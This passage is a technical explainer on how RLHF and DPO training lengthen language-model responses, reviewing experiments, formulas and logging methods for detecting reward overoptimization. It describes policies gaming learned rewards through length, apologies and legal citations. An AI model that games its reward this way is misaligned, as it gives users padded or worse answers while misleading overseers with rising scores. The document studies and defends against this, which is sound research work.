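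Some of the gain from longer bins may be deserved, since longer answers can contain more. The mean lengths don't show how many responses left the annotated range. On WebGPT, the policy started well below the average length of the labelled answers, so a large part of its growth probably stayed within the range. The study is strong evidence that PPO raises reward through length, but weaker evidence of extrapolation beyond that range.

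The response limit in the WebGPT run was 156 tokens during training and 256 during evaluation, where the policy averaged 230. The training logs therefore could not have shown most of the growth in length.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored content:

```
reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |
```

The target was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. A set of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with the supervised model's responses. Each cell gives the mean length and the win rate:

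| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO with the reward model | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length formula, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised responses | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length formula did about as well as the learned reward model. The simulated annotators may favour length, but that can't explain everything, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest-of-eight responses were longer than those from the length formula and did worse. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive text, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. A rising win rate during PPO therefore doesn't show that the reward model has learned much besides length.

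### Which interventions worked

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the pipeline. The table gives mean length and the win rate against standard PPO, and a dash marks a combination without a result:

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| β raised from 0.04 to 0.12 | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Scores standardized with a moving average | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
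| Length penalty added to the score | – | – | 72, 44% |
| Long responses left out of updates | 127, 48% | – | – |
| Comparisons balanced by length | – | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added as rejected | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Only low-confidence comparisons | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No change worked in every case. Penalizing length or leaving out long responses often stopped the reward from rising at all, which suggests that PPO had relied heavily on length to raise it. None of the changes to PPO itself kept responses at their original length.

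The larger β also tests the drift formula, under which tripling β should cut length growth to a third. Growth fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and on RLCD it rose from 35 to 38. The length limit hides some of the growth, and runs of 150 to 200 steps may have ended before they reached the optimum. The formula therefore can't replace monitoring length during the run.

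The best result came from balancing the Stack comparisons so that, for any difference in length, the longer response won as often as the shorter one. The correlation between length and score within a prompt fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then produced responses shorter than the supervised model's, and the simulated annotators preferred them to those of standard PPO. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62 after balancing. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model chose correctly in 52.6% of held-out pairs, barely better than chance.

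A small imbalance in the labels can produce a strong bias in the scores. WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for length, with the longer response winning 55.7% of comparisons, but its reward model had the highest within-prompt correlation between length and score, at 0.72. Singhal and colleagues tracked each comparison over several passes of reward-model training and found that the model's confidence stayed low on most of them. Its confident predictions mostly favoured the longer response, including in many comparisons where annotators had preferred the shorter one. When other features are hard to learn, length can dominate the scores even if it only weakly predicts the labels.

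PPO does not lengthen responses by itself. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model for harmlessness whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with response length. PPO against that model had not increased response length once training converged.

### Growth up to the generation limit

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tracked average length during training for several methods. They trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a length limit of 512 tokens. A larger reward model supplied the labels and stood in for human judgement, as in the gold-reward experiments above.

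Responses approached the maximum length under PPO without a KL penalty, and also under a version that averaged the scores of four reward models and subtracted a penalty when they disagreed. The four models were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, so they may all have overrated long responses. Using the lowest of the four scores gave shorter responses, as did adding a KL penalty. The paper's own method, which lowers the estimated value of tokens that are very unlikely in the reward model's training data, also kept responses from approaching the maximum, without explicitly controlling length.

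Dai and colleagues used the same unlikely tokens to measure the reward model's accuracy on unfamiliar responses. They paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the reward model ranked the pair the same way as the larger reward model. Over three PPO runs, the rankings matched for 72% to 76% of pairs without unlikely tokens but for only 58% to 62% of pairs with them. The share of responses containing such tokens rose during training.

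This measure gives more direct evidence of failure outside the training data than a length curve does, but it partly depends on length. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being unlikely, about 10% of 100-token responses contain at least one unlikely token, compared with 39% of 500-token responses. The measure would also miss a long response of ordinary tokens, even if annotators had never judged anything that long. A developer concerned about length therefore still has to compare response lengths with the range annotators judged.

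### What to log

The most useful length figures are the median and the upper percentiles, plotted on the same chart as the end of the annotated range. The mean rises too late; in the worked example, it is still 120 tokens after one round, when the 95th percentile has reached 161. As in a length sweep, each type of prompt needs its own curve.

Scores within length bins show how much of the reward gain depends on length. Before pooling prompts, the developer should subtract the reference policy's average score for the same prompt from each response's score. The bins should extend past the range of lengths annotators judged. If the average score keeps rising across the bins beyond that range, the reward model is still favouring length or something that comes with it.

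The developer should also record the share of responses that reach the generation limit without ending. When this share rises, the mean length can level off even though responses would keep getting longer without the limit. The developer could detect this growth, including the growth that was missed on WebGPT, by sampling a few hundred responses at each checkpoint with twice the usual limit.

The developer should log the total KL per response and note how the training program estimates it, because methods differ. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), for example, averages the log ratio over tokens. A stable KL also does not mean that length is under control. In the standard runs of Singhal and colleagues, KL usually fell in the second half of training, but the policies still ended with much longer responses.

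KL and length can also be checked against each other. If the mean length has grown by more than the limit of s·√(2·KL) given earlier, either the reference lengths have a longer tail than a normal distribution or the logged KL is not the total per response.

None of these figures measures quality, so the developer also needs human judgements at matched length. Annotators compare a response from the current policy with a reference response of about the same length to the same prompt. If they prefer the current policy's response, the policy has improved in something other than length. Annotators should also compare the current policy's longer responses with its shorter ones, to find out how much the added length improves them. A hundred comparisons give a standard error of about five percentage points in the preference rate.

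Matching responses by length gets harder as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which almost never writes such long responses. Nearby checkpoints still overlap in length. In the worked example, the mean lengths at rounds 3 and 5 are only 19 tokens apart. The developer can match each checkpoint with a recent one, convert the preferences to Bradley-Terry score differences, and add up the differences.

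### Distinguishing extrapolation from other causes

Length can grow for several reasons, and a length curve alone does not separate them:

| Cause | Do people agree that longer responses are better? | Which responses lengthen? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extrapolation | Yes inside the annotated range, no beyond it | Mainly those with high scores |
| Wrong slope inside the range | Less than the reward model predicts, even inside the range | Mainly those with high scores |
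| Better answers that need more words | Yes, at the new lengths too | Mainly those with high scores |
| GRPO's division by length | Not necessarily | Mainly those with low scores |

Extrapolation is the likely cause if a growing share of responses lies beyond the range of lengths annotators judged, scores there still rise with length, and annotators no longer prefer the longer response. Comparing scores with annotators' preferences inside the range is essential, because if annotators already disagree with the scores there, more labels at the new lengths would fix only part of the problem. Several causes can also occur together.

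Experiments by Huang and colleagues show how hard it can be to rule out real improvement when responses get longer. The team used four online algorithms to train two policies against a reward model released in 2025. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as judge, responses became 31% to 47% longer for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% to 21% longer for LLaMA3-8B. Training the Qwen policy with GRPO raised its win rate from 15.8% to 25.6%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 22.7%, so most of the gain remained. But REINFORCE++, which produced the longest responses, had a higher raw win rate than GRPO (26.4%) and a lower adjusted one (21.4%). In that comparison, the extra length seems to have raised the win rate without improving the answers.

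GRPO's division by length affects training independently of the reward model. The usual GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response, which divides the advantage (the standardized score described earlier) by the number of tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 400. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01, and each token of the long one gets −0.0025. Training discourages the long wrong answer less, so it becomes more probable relative to the short one.

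For correct answers the effect is reversed, because a short answer is reinforced more strongly per token. Wrong answers can therefore get longer while correct ones get shorter, even with a perfectly accurate reward that ignores length. Plotting length separately for high-scoring and low-scoring responses helps detect this effect, and dividing by the same constant for every response, instead of by the response's length, removes it. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GRPO lengthened responses no more than the other algorithms did, so dividing by length was probably not the main cause of the growth there.

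### Apologies, citations and legal phrasing

The same loop can amplify other features. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy used apologies persistently, and training collapsed. They offer this as an illustration and give no frequencies, so we can't tell whether the policy left the range annotators judged. Annotators may have judged many responses with one apology, but a response with five, or with an apology where nothing had gone wrong, is more likely to fall outside that range. For features like this, developers should count repetitions within each response as well as the share of responses that contain the feature.

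Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. They wrote the reward formula themselves, with weights of 1.0 for citations, 0.7 for legal terms and 0.3 for length, each standardized and capped. The experiment shows what happens when a policy optimizes a reward known to be faulty. It does not show a reward model extrapolating beyond an annotated range, because the reward was not learned from preferences.

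Citations per response rose from 0.06 to 0.61, and legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words. Length had the smallest weight but changed the most relative to its spread, probably because few of the original responses contained a citation, while every batch contained responses of different lengths, so training could reinforce the longer ones.

Accuracy on 320 questions fell from 50.0%, which is chance level, to 7.2%. This was mostly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but responses were limited to 256 tokens and the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit. In the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the limit may have cut off the answers, and that they can't yet distinguish this from a learned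 tendency to avoid answering. Logging truncated responses would have exposed the problem early.

The run also seems to show harm at a very low KL. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the logged KL rose from 0.0009 to 0.007, while accuracy on 84 questions fell from 50% to 33%. But Sahoo and Shenk call the KL values approximate and do not explain how they computed them. If the values are per-token averages, as is common with GRPO, 0.007 adds up to about one nat over a 140-token response. In the worked example, one nat is enough to lengthen responses by 35 tokens.

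## Watching for length growth in DPO

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, so it lacks the feedback loop that lengthens responses in online training. DPO policies still produce responses outside the range annotators judged, and the usual training log does not show this because training never samples from the policy.

### How far the responses move

Park and colleagues measured this growth with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Response lengths vary much more in one of their two datasets than in the other:

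| Dataset | Chosen: mean | Chosen: median | Chosen: standard deviation | Rejected: mean | Rejected: median | Rejected: standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and Harmless | 79.6 | 57 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 51 | 73.3 |
| TL;DR | 37.9 | 36 | 13.9 | 35.2 | 34 | 13.4 |

The trained policies wrote about twice as much on average. A summary twice as long as the average chosen one is 2.7 standard deviations above that average, so annotators must have judged very few summaries that long. A dialogue answer twice the average length is only about one standard deviation above the average, and annotators judged many answers that long. The policy's average dialogue answer may therefore be within the range annotators judged, with only its longest answers beyond it.

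Park and colleagues trained policies with β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled 256 answers from each. Smaller values of β gave longer answers, as the drift formula predicts.

On the dialogues, with β at 0.1, the policy's answers grew to almost twice the length of the supervised model's within the first tenth of an epoch (an epoch is one pass through the comparisons). The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, but length and KL kept rising for the rest of the two epochs.

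One of Park and colleagues' sample answers shows how little the extra tokens can add. A user who wants to move furniture asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The supervised model answers "No." The DPO policy writes more than 100 words, suggests buying a driver's manual, and ends with a remark about plastic packaging. They chose their samples to show cases where their method did better, so this one doesn't show how common the problem is.

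### What the implicit reward shows about extrapolation

Park and colleagues attribute the growth to extrapolation by DPO's implicit reward, which is β times the log ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the reference policy's. This reward was nearly unrelated to length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers.

The contrast does not prove that the slope is steeper outside the range, because explained variance also depends on how widely the lengths vary. If b is the slope, s the standard deviation of length and v the variance in implicit reward that is unrelated to length, then

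```
share of variance explained = b²s² / (b²s² + v)
```

Suppose the implicit reward rises by 0.005 with each additional token, at every length, and its variation unrelated to length has a standard deviation of 0.3. If lengths have a standard deviation of 14 tokens, about that of the TL;DR summaries, length explains 5% of the variance in the implicit reward. If they have a standard deviation of 40 tokens, length explains 31%, although the slope is the same.

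A wider spread of lengths is a less plausible explanation for the dialogues, where the dataset's answers already have a standard deviation of 74 tokens. If length explained 1% of the variance there, it could explain 30% only if the standard deviation grew about 6.5 times, to 480 tokens, with the other variation unchanged. But lengths between 0 and the generation limit of 512 can't have a standard deviation above 256. The explanation is even less plausible for the models that Park and colleagues trained with a strong length penalty. Their implicit reward fell with length on the dataset but rose with length on their own answers, and a wider spread can't reverse the sign of a slope.

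The slope can also mislead because the implicit reward tends to accumulate over the tokens of a policy's own answers. At each position, the expected log ratio of the next token is the KL divergence between the trained and reference policies, which is never negative. If training changes a policy's wording by 0.05 nats per token but leaves its lengths unchanged, then with β at 0.1 the implicit reward rises on average by 0.005 per token, even though the policy has no preference for length. If the lengths average 75 tokens with a standard deviation of 40, and the log ratios of individual tokens are independent and normal, length explains about 35% of the variance in implicit reward.

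The effect reverses on the reference policy's answers, where the expected log ratio of each token is zero or negative, so the implicit reward tends to fall with length. Dataset answers resemble the reference policy's more closely than the trained policy's, since developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen answers before DPO. Some of the contrast that Park and colleagues found would therefore appear even without extrapolation. Their length measurements are good evidence that DPO policies leave the annotated range, but their regressions are weaker evidence that a learned preference for length grows stronger there.

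A developer can remove the effect of wording by comparing how often the two policies write responses of each length:

```
implicit reward for length L = β · ln( policy's share at L / reference policy's share at L )
```

Suppose both policies write 40% of their responses to a set of prompts at 100 to 149 tokens. The reference policy writes 5% at 150 to 199 tokens, and the trained policy writes 15%. With β at 0.1, the implicit reward for length rises by 0.1 × ln 3, or 0.11, over 50 tokens, a slope of 0.0022 per token. If training had changed only the wording, the two policies would have equal shares in each bin and the slope would be zero. The estimate is unreliable at lengths the reference policy rarely writes, because those bins contain too few of its responses.

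### Model size, KL budget and the decline in win rate

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO overoptimizes as PPO does. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, using seven values of β for each. They also tested two related losses, IPO and SLiC, which use the same difference in log ratios as DPO. IPO pushes the difference towards a fixed value with a squared loss, while SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the difference is large enough. They used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

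As the KL grew, win rates first rose and then fell under all three losses. Runs with a small β, which allow more KL, often reached their best win rate after a quarter of the data and then declined. The smallest model reached the highest KL, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. IPO was the least affected of the three losses and showed little or no decline with the largest model. Further runs with Gemma 2, a newer 2-billion-parameter model, on the Helpful and Harmless data showed similar patterns.

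The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning results also fits these win rates well, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL fits them about equally well. The experiment therefore confirms that win rates peak and then decline, but it doesn't establish the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues then regressed the log ratio on length for every model size and checkpoint, using each policy's own summaries. Length explained far more of the variance for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger models. For every model size, it explained more at smaller KL budgets.

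The drift calculation doesn't predict the effect of the budget. It sets the log ratio to the score divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt, so a smaller β magnifies the part due to length and everything else equally. The share explained by length stays the same, for the same reason that β doesn't affect how features divide the KL. The accumulation of log ratios over tokens predicts that this share rises with the KL, the opposite of what Rafailov and colleagues found. In the example above, raising the KL from 0.05 to 0.2 nats per token would increase the share from 35% to 68%.

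They hypothesize that a model with limited capacity (few parameters or a small KL budget) relies more on simple features such as length. The order in which a model learns features could produce the same pattern. If a policy learns to write more before it learns anything subtler, length will account for most of the early change and a smaller share later. The run in which answers almost doubled in length during the first tenth of an epoch fits this second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

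Either explanation makes a small KL budget less reassuring. The budget limits how far the policy can move, but a larger part of that movement may be a change in response length.

### Why the loss leaves unseen responses free

The DPO loss contains only the probabilities of responses in the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the consequence with one prompt and three possible responses. One annotator prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of the first two by the same factor, whatever that factor is.

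Suppose the reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. A policy that keeps these values minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives the first two 0.5% each and the unjudged response 99%. The second policy has a KL of 3.8 nats from the reference policy, but DPO never calculates that KL. PPO's KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, including those nobody judged, whereas β in DPO affects only how far training separates the responses within each pair.

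Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many policies minimize the loss while placing probability on unjudged responses, provided that the comparisons leave some combination of the judged responses' probabilities undetermined and each prompt has at least one response that nobody compared. They also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial task with three actions at each step and a single preference between two sequences. Training with DPO, IPO and SLiC each shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. The favored sequences varied between repeated DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss is the same whichever of them the network favors.

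This explains how the policy can leave the annotated range without increasing the loss, but not why its responses get longer rather than shorter, since the loss doesn't penalize very short unjudged responses either. The direction must come from how the network generalizes, and one possible reason is the way language models end a response.

The earlier reference policy stops with probability 0.02 after each token. If all comparisons involve responses of up to 150 tokens, annotators' preferences have a slope of 0.0081 per token, and β is 0.6, then a policy that stops with probability 0.0067 after each token fits the comparisons perfectly. About 36% of its responses exceed 150 tokens, compared with 5% for the reference policy. A second policy that has the same relative probabilities for lengths up to 150 tokens but never produces longer responses fits just as well. To behave like the second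 policy, the network would have to learn a special rule at 150 tokens, and the data provide no training signal for one.

### Whether summing over tokens causes the growth

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, propose a different cause. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

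```
implicit reward = β · Σ over tokens of log( π(token) / π_ref(token) )
```

DPO scores a response by adding up one term per token. "Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence" argues that this sum exaggerates the difference in reward when the chosen response is longer, and understates the chosen response's quality when it is shorter. The paper's method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each response as the shorter one contains, and adds up only those tokens' terms.

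To test the argument, they used UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 comparisons labeled by a GPT model. They extracted one set of 27,000 pairs in which the chosen response was longer and another in which it was shorter, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on each. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following:

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
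| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 52.0 | 52.8 |
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |

Training DPO on only the pairs with shorter chosen responses lowered its score for following instructions to 6.0, from 43.8 with all the pairs. Lu and colleagues attribute this to underestimated rewards. But the policy may also have learned from these pairs that shorter is always better, and extrapolated to answers too short to be useful. SamPO would help in that case as well, because it discards the extra tokens of the longer response. The experiment therefore shows that differences in length have a large effect on DPO, but it does not distinguish between the two explanations.

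DPO sums over tokens because its derivation uses the probability of a whole response, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. At the start of training, the trained policy and the reference policy are identical, so every term is zero and the sum doesn't favor long responses. Length does affect the size of the updates, since a longer response has more tokens whose probabilities training tries to raise or lower. But this strengthens the push towards a long chosen response and the push away from a long rejected one equally, so a net bias requires an imbalance in the data or an asymmetry in how the network learns.

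Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a mathematical argument for such an asymmetry. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and find that the sizes of the two derivatives have the ratio

```
π(rejected) / π(chosen)
```

Longer responses have much lower probabilities. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO mainly changes the probability of the longer response in each pair, raising it if that response was chosen and lowering it if it was rejected. Making a long rejected response less likely doesn't make a short one more likely, so the policy becomes wordier.

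The ratio is correct, but it doesn't carry over to the actual updates. A small change in the network's parameters changes a probability by the probability itself times the change in its logarithm, and the extra factor of the probability cancels the ratio exactly. The derivatives with respect to the two log probabilities therefore have the same size and opposite signs, whatever the lengths. If the chosen response has a probability of e⁻²⁰⁰ and the rejected one e⁻¹⁰⁰, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, but these derivatives are still equal in size. LD-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues built on the argument, may still be useful. It multiplies the log probabilities of tokens beyond the shorter response's length by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 ignores those tokens.

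SamPO's effect on length differs between datasets. Lu and colleagues report that with Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues, SamPO's responses averaged 113 tokens and DPO's 250. On TL;DR, SamPO's summaries were longer, averaging 70 tokens to DPO's 54. SamPO had a higher win rate than DPO against the supervised model on both datasets, so it may help for reasons unrelated to length. In a test with a 72-billion-parameter model, human annotators accepted 78% of SamPO's answers and 72% of DPO's.

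Dividing the sum by the response's length is simpler. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues tested this method, called LN-DPO, on Phi-3 Medium in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). At the best settings they found for each method, DPO's responses averaged 120 tokens at a KL of 55 nats. LN-DPO's were 16% shorter with 26% less KL, and scored about the same on a separate reward model. At less successful settings, LN-DPO's length advantage shrank, and very long responses were sometimes more common than with DPO.

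### Length-regularized DPO

Park and colleagues put a penalty on length into the objective from which DPO derives its loss. The policy then maximizes

```
expected [ r(x, y) − α·|y| ] − β · KL( π || π_ref )
```

where |y| is the number of tokens and α the penalty for each. The optimum has the same form as before, with r(x, y) − α|y| in place of r(x, y). Solving it for the reward gives

```
r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x) + α|y|
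```

In the Bradley-Terry loss, the term with Z(x) cancels and the lengths remain:

```
loss = − average over pairs of log σ( difference in implicit reward
                                    + α · ( |chosen| − |rejected| ) )
```

The last term attributes part of each choice to length, so the policy needs to learn only the rest. With α at 0.05, the value Park and colleagues give for one TL;DR comparison, a response 20 tokens longer than the other response starts with a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. In the first update, the pair has a weight of 0.27 if annotators chose the longer response and 0.73 if they chose the shorter one, instead of the usual 0.5.

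Subtracting α from the slope in the drift formula gives a change in mean length of s²(b − α)/β, which is a rough guide to how large α should be. In the worked example at β = 0.1, an α of 0.005 would reduce the growth from 51 tokens to 19, and an α of 0.01 would make responses 12 tokens shorter than the reference policy's. The calculation assumes that the penalty applies at every length, as it does in the new objective. But the DPO loss applies α only to the length differences in the comparisons, and it still does not constrain responses that annotators didn't judge. This may be why the regularized models of Park and colleagues still showed a strong relation between length and implicit reward on the models' own answers.

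At the same β, the method shortened responses considerably on average. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Park and colleagues also compared policies with similar response lengths. Regularized policies trained with a small β produced responses about as long as those of ordinary policies trained at β = 0.5, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. Their KL was also higher, so they had changed more in ways other than length. In the run over two epochs, the regularized policy improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of its KL, and almost half its response length.

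Later results vary. Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogues and found almost no reduction, with 246 tokens for the regularized method and 250 for DPO. Their table gives the same average for another method to two decimal places, so one of the entries may be a copying error. On newer models, Liu and colleagues found that the regularized method reliably kept responses short. The cells give the average tokens on AlpacaEval 2 and the win rate adjusted for length:

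| Starting model | Before | DPO | Length-regularized | SamPO | LD-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 220, 6.6% | 266, 6.7% | 198, 7.6% | 259, 8.8% | 208, 10.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 452, 23.5% | 487, 25.5% | 461, 26.3% | 484, 26.1% | 449, 28.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 167, 8.4% | 235, 12.6% | 155, 12.2% | 200, 14.6% | 144, 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 326, 38.3% | 393, 40.2% | 318, 41.1% | 368, 40.8% | 308, 44.0% |
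| Qwen2 7B, base | 173, 7.6% | 204, 10.2% | 168, 8.8% | 187, 10.9% | 155, 12.1% |
| Qwen2 7B, instruct | 373, 34.1% | 437, 35.6% | 365, 38.9% | 399, 37.1% | 356, 40.9% |

LD-DPO had the best win rate for every model, but part of its lead may come from a wider search, since Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its factor and describe only one setting, α = 0.05, for the length-regularized method. The best factor was 0.3 for Llama 2 chat, 0.5 for Llama 3 instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2 instruct, so the more capable models needed less correction. This resembles the effect of model size that Rafailov and colleagues found, although Llama 2 chat needed the most correction despite having the most parameters of the three.

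Ordinary DPO lengthened these models' responses by 8% to 41%, much less than the doubling in the earlier Pythia experiments. The growth can vary even for a single model. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B instruct on the same comparisons and tested it on the same benchmark, but its average response length barely changed, from 421 tokens to 422. They suggest that the model's extensive earlier preference training made its length stable. Such training doesn't guarantee stability, though, since Liu and colleagues found growth from 326 to 393 tokens.

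Controlling length does not remove overoptimization. When Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with the length penalty, its win rate still rose and then fell as the KL grew. They say the penalty might have made the decline worse. At low KL, the regularized model had a lower raw win rate than ordinary DPO, but a higher one after adjustment for length. The fall in quality must have causes besides length.

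### Training on rewards instead of choices

More recent evidence points to the step that turns scores into choices. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, introduce a method, QRPO, that trains on the scores of individual responses instead of pairs. It first replaces each score by its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If the scores are continuous, their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The normalizing constant of the optimum, which nobody can usually calculate, then has a simple value:

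```
Z = β · ( exp(1/β) − 1 )
```

QRPO fits the policy to the optimum with a squared loss, so each training response has a definite target:

```
β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )  →  quantile − β log Z
```

At β = 0.1, QRPO should make the highest-scoring responses ten times as probable as before and reduce a response of median score to about 7% of its former probability. QRPO determines the probability of each response it trains on, whereas DPO determines only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses.

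The quantile also caps the reward. A very long response can't earn more than 1, however steeply the reward model extrapolates. If length alone determined the score in the worked example, the optimal policy would average about 138 tokens at β = 0.1 and 156 at β = 0.02, compared with 151 and 353 under the original scores. The cap limits the growth but does not correct the reward model, which would still rank the longest response first.

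Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, testing each method in more than 200 settings using Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. SimPO uses the average log probability per token and has no reference policy. REBEL trains on pairs, but it fits the difference in log ratios to the difference in the reward model's scores. Matrenok and colleagues report that DPO and SimPO, unlike QRPO and REBEL, produced strongly length-biased policies, although SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's.

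The pattern counts against the argument that summing over tokens causes the length bias. SimPO averages over tokens and was still biased, while QRPO and REBEL use the full sum and were not. REBEL's loss also determines only differences within pairs, so the freedom this leaves for unseen responses cannot be enough to cause the bias either. DPO and SimPO are both trained on which response won but not by how much.

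Suppose a reward model scores a longer response 0.1 higher than a shorter one, which would mean the longer one is preferred about 52% of the time. REBEL trains the policy towards a gap of 0.1. DPO receives only the label "chosen", and for a single pair its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as it would if the scores had differed by 3.0. If length often decides between otherwise nearly equal responses, many such small differences can add up to a strong preference for longer ones.

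This evidence comes from comparisons that a reward model labeled. Human annotators usually only choose between responses, so a developer who wants to use QRPO or REBEL on their judgments has to train a reward model first. That model may also overrate length, but it scores only responses from the dataset and the reference policy, so changes in the policy during training cannot make it score responses further outside the range annotators judged.

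### What to check during a run

Since DPO training produces no samples, the developer has to generate them from saved checkpoints. The first checkpoint should come early, perhaps after 5% of the data, because response length can almost double within the first 10%. A few hundred responses per checkpoint are enough to plot the same length figures as for online training and to estimate the total KL per response, which many DPO programs do not record.

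The metrics that DPO programs usually record are poor indicators of quality. Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation, within any one model size, between a policy's win rate and how accurately its implicit reward ranked the pairs. Training loss was no better at predicting win rate. Both measures can therefore look good while a policy's responses get longer and worse.

Rafailov and colleagues explain that some decline in the probability of the chosen responses is normal during training, though it sometimes worries developers. If the reference policy has learned to imitate the chosen responses, their average log ratio is approximately −KL(reference ‖ policy), so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. In their runs, win rates rose at first as this probability fell and declined only later. A falling probability means that the policy is moving towards other responses,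 and developers can check samples to see whether those are longer.

The developer can check whether the policy has learned to prefer length by comparing the shares of responses in each length bin, as described above, at every checkpoint. If the slope across bins stays the same beyond the annotated range, the policy is extrapolating the preference it learned within that range. Regressions of the implicit reward on length should compare responses to the same prompt and report the slope as well as the explained variance. A positive slope on the policy's own responses may come from accumulated changes in wording. A positive slope on long responses written by the reference policy is much stronger evidence of a preference for length, because accumulated wording changes push the slope down on those responses.

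Choosing a checkpoint requires a judge that does not favor length. Park and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's bias toward longer answers helped produce the early peak in their unregularized run. Human comparisons of answers matched for length, as in online training, avoid this problem.

Finally, a pilot run may not reliably predict the main one. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the smallest model relied on length most and declined earliest, so a pilot on a small model may exaggerate the problem. A pilot with a high β may also misrepresent it, because a high β keeps the KL small, and length can then account for more of the change.

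## Correcting the reward outside the annotated range

When responses keep getting longer without getting better, the developer can stop the run early or change the reward. Most published corrections try to make the reward model less sensitive to length, and their effect at lengths annotators never judged depends on how the network generalizes. Only labels on long responses provide evidence of what people think of them, so the other methods rely on an assumption, usually that extra length has no value.

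### Labelling the policy's own responses

The most direct correction is to collect annotators' comparisons of the trained policy's responses, add them to the data, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In the worked example, the policy at β = 0.05 averages 201 tokens with a standard deviation of 25, so labels on its responses would raise the upper end of the annotated range from 150 tokens to about 250. Suppose the retrained reward model correctly fits the true reward's decline of 0.0081 per token beyond 150 tokens. At the same β, the new policy then averages 144 tokens. Its true reward is 0.35 above the reference policy's, whereas the first policy's was 0.01 below.

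Two responses from the 201-token policy differ in length by only 28 tokens on average, and almost none are shorter than 150 tokens. To connect the new comparisons to the old range, annotators should also compare some of these responses with the reference policy's responses to the same prompts.

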